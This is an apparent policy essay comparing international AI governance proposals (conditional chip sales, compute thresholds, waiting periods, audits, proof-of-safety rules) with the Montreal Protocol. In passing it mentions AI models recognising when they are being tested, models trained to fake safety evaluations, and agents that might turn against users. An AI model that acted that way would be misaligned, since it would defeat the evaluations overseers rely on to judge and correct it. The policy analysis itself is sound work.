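A permanent ban leaves the country with fewer chips and no reason to change its policy. Only the conditional offer makes limits attractive, and only while foreign chips are worth more than 5 points. The offer loses value as China learns to make its own chips, so chips could serve as a trade measure only for a limited time. Selling chips is also risky, because a country could stockpile them and then abandon its limits.

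*International Governance of Civilian AI*, a 2023 proposal by Robert Trager and colleagues, comes closest to the Montreal design. An international body would certify countries whose AI regulation met its standards. Members could refuse to export specialised chips to uncertified countries or to import goods made there with AI. The import ban would be as hard to enforce as a ban on circuit boards washed in CFC-113.

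The proposed treaties that Scholefield and colleagues reviewed set thresholds for regulation anywhere from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ training operations, a ten-thousandfold difference. Some would reserve larger training runs for a joint international laboratory. Scholefield and colleagues recommend a treaty under which national AI safety institutes would audit every model above a threshold and could pause its development.

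Conditional chip sales would also need inspectors. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) compares five security agreements and finds that verification mattered greatly. The treaty against biological weapons has no formal inspections, and the Soviet Union ran a secret weapons programme until defectors exposed it. The Wassenaar Arrangement, which coordinates export controls on arms and sensitive technology, decides by consensus, which has let Russia block updates to its lists. A chip treaty with the same rule could soon be controlling obsolete chips. The Montreal Protocol's two-thirds vote would suit fast-changing technology better, but the United States and China are unlikely to let other countries outvote them on AI.

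### Rivalry and speed

Many governments think AI might decide a war, which they never thought about refrigeration. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that Trump rejected Amodei's September call for a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". China's state-run *Global Times* called the proposal an attempt to hold back Chinese AI. The objection to American limits is that China would catch up while American companies waited.

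Amodei rejects a full pause partly for this reason, but he thinks the American lead leaves room for some delay. He wants a law that would make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next generation. This is meant to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their successors without human involvement. Mathur puts the gap between American and Chinese models at 6 to 12 months. If each 90-day wait delayed the next model by the full 90 days, two generations would use up six months, but companies would do other research during the wait and lose less. The lead could therefore allow a few short delays, but not a long search for a new kind of AI, unless chip controls widened the gap or China accepted limits too.

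The two governments agreed in September to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents, and Amodei wants cooperation on safety to continue alongside chip controls. That cooperation would be hard to sustain if Beijing sees the controls as a plan to keep China behind, and the *Global Times* reaction suggests that it does.

Legislatures are also slow, as Amodei argues in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026). The Montreal Protocol came thirteen years after the theory of ozone loss, but CFC-12 was still the same molecule. Amodei notes that in four years AI models went from barely writing a correct line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies, so a limit written for one generation of models may not fit the next.

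Governments can reduce this problem by making a law's numbers easy to adjust, as they did in the ozone treaty. Scholefield and colleagues found one proposal for yearly reviews of a compute limit and another for reviews every couple of months. Amodei wants companies to agree on voluntary standards while legislators work, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. But Anthropic's abandoned pause shows that competition can make such standards fail. Preparation would help more. In July 2026, 1,224 employees of leading AI companies asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing AI development in case that became necessary. Their letter, reprinted in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, says such tools do not yet exist.

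### Whether researchers would know what to look for

Limits on AI might stop the safety research they are meant to encourage. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei argues that the pause some people proposed in 2023 would have achieved little because models were too weak to deceive or act on their own. He says studying them for signs of dangerous behaviour would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. If governments had frozen AI in 2023, safety researchers might not have discovered that models can recognise when they are being tested.

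This is a good argument against the 2023 pause, but a weaker one against limits now. Amodei calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" for safety work, and thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. The CFC limits never stopped chemists from making a few grams of a new compound, and an AI rule could restrict new, larger models while leaving researchers free to study existing ones. Anthropic is testing a small version of this. For 14 days after it finishes training a model that advances the state of the art, it will not use the model to make the next generation more capable, but it can still use it for safety and security research. Safety research will sometimes be hard to separate from work on capabilities, because a method that makes agents follow instructions better also makes them more useful.

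A deeper objection is that AI researchers have no equivalent of the 14 molecules that chemists could investigate in 1987. Amodei says the extra time would go into better alignment, interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), testing and what he calls operational excellence. None of these is a specification for a safe system. Mowshowitz complains that Amodei never explains why he believes AI can be built safely, or how Anthropic would know if it could not be.

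Regulators don't need to name a design, however, and the ozone treaty never did. An AI law could require developers to present evidence of safety, but nobody can yet say how much evidence is enough. Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests models for the government, says current evaluations cannot certify that a system is safe. The researcher Luca Righetti recommends starting with the test that would convince a sceptical policymaker, such as a controlled trial of whether a model helps non-experts make a bioweapon, and working backwards to a practical one. That would give researchers a target for at least one kind of misuse, but no similar trial could show that a system won't turn against its users years later.

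### Which limits could change the design

A limit encourages a safer design only if that design gets easier treatment. HFC-134a did, because it counted as zero ODP-tonnes.

| Limit | Cheapest way to comply | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Cap on training compute | Better algorithms and data | Mostly delay, with some encouragement for narrow tools |
| Fixed waiting period | Wait | Delay, with more time for testing |
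| Audits and inspectors inside companies | Better records and procedures | Fewer careless accidents with the same kind of system |
| Proof of safety before use, with power to block | Whatever passes the test | New designs, if the test is hard to cheat |
| Ban on unsupervised agents in particular uses | Tools, or agents with formal guarantees | New designs for those uses |

A compute cap gives companies no reason to prefer a safe agent to a dangerous one, though it still allows narrow tools such as AlphaFold.

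A waiting period can give developers more reason to build safer systems if its length depends on evidence of safety. Amodei would let regulators extend the 60 to 90 days. If they added 60 days for a model with weak evidence of safety, and each day of delay cost the developer $10 million, stronger evidence would save it $600 million, which would pay for a lot of research. If every model had to wait the same 90 days, safety research would not shorten the delay.

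Audits would make existing systems safer if auditors could act on what they found. Embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company with access like an employee's, could catch careless practices that would not show up in a written report. Mowshowitz doubts that either audits or risk reports are enforced strongly enough, and says that companies have not given evaluators all the access promised. Even with full access, evaluators would mainly check whether a company followed its procedures, and would have little reason to tell it to build a different kind of system.

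Requiring proof of safety comes closest to how the ozone treaty worked, since companies could sell any design that passed. But if the test measures only behaviour that a model can fake, companies will train models to pass it. The proposed ban on superintelligence applies to what a system can do, so it would prohibit even a perfectly aligned superintelligence. Companies would have good reason to build narrower systems, but no reason to work out how to make a superintelligent one safe.

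Limits on particular uses are the most promising place to start. A government could forbid AI agents to operate power-grid equipment unless a person approves each action or a verified program blocks dangerous ones. Engineers can describe the physics of a power grid and much of what must not happen, so formal guarantees are more realistic there than for a general agent. Grid operators would have to buy systems that met the rule, which would give developers paying customers and a reason to lower the cost. If the systems worked, regulators could extend the rule to water supplies or chemical plants. The rule would do little about an agent that breaks into the grid from outside, because its owner would never have applied for permission.
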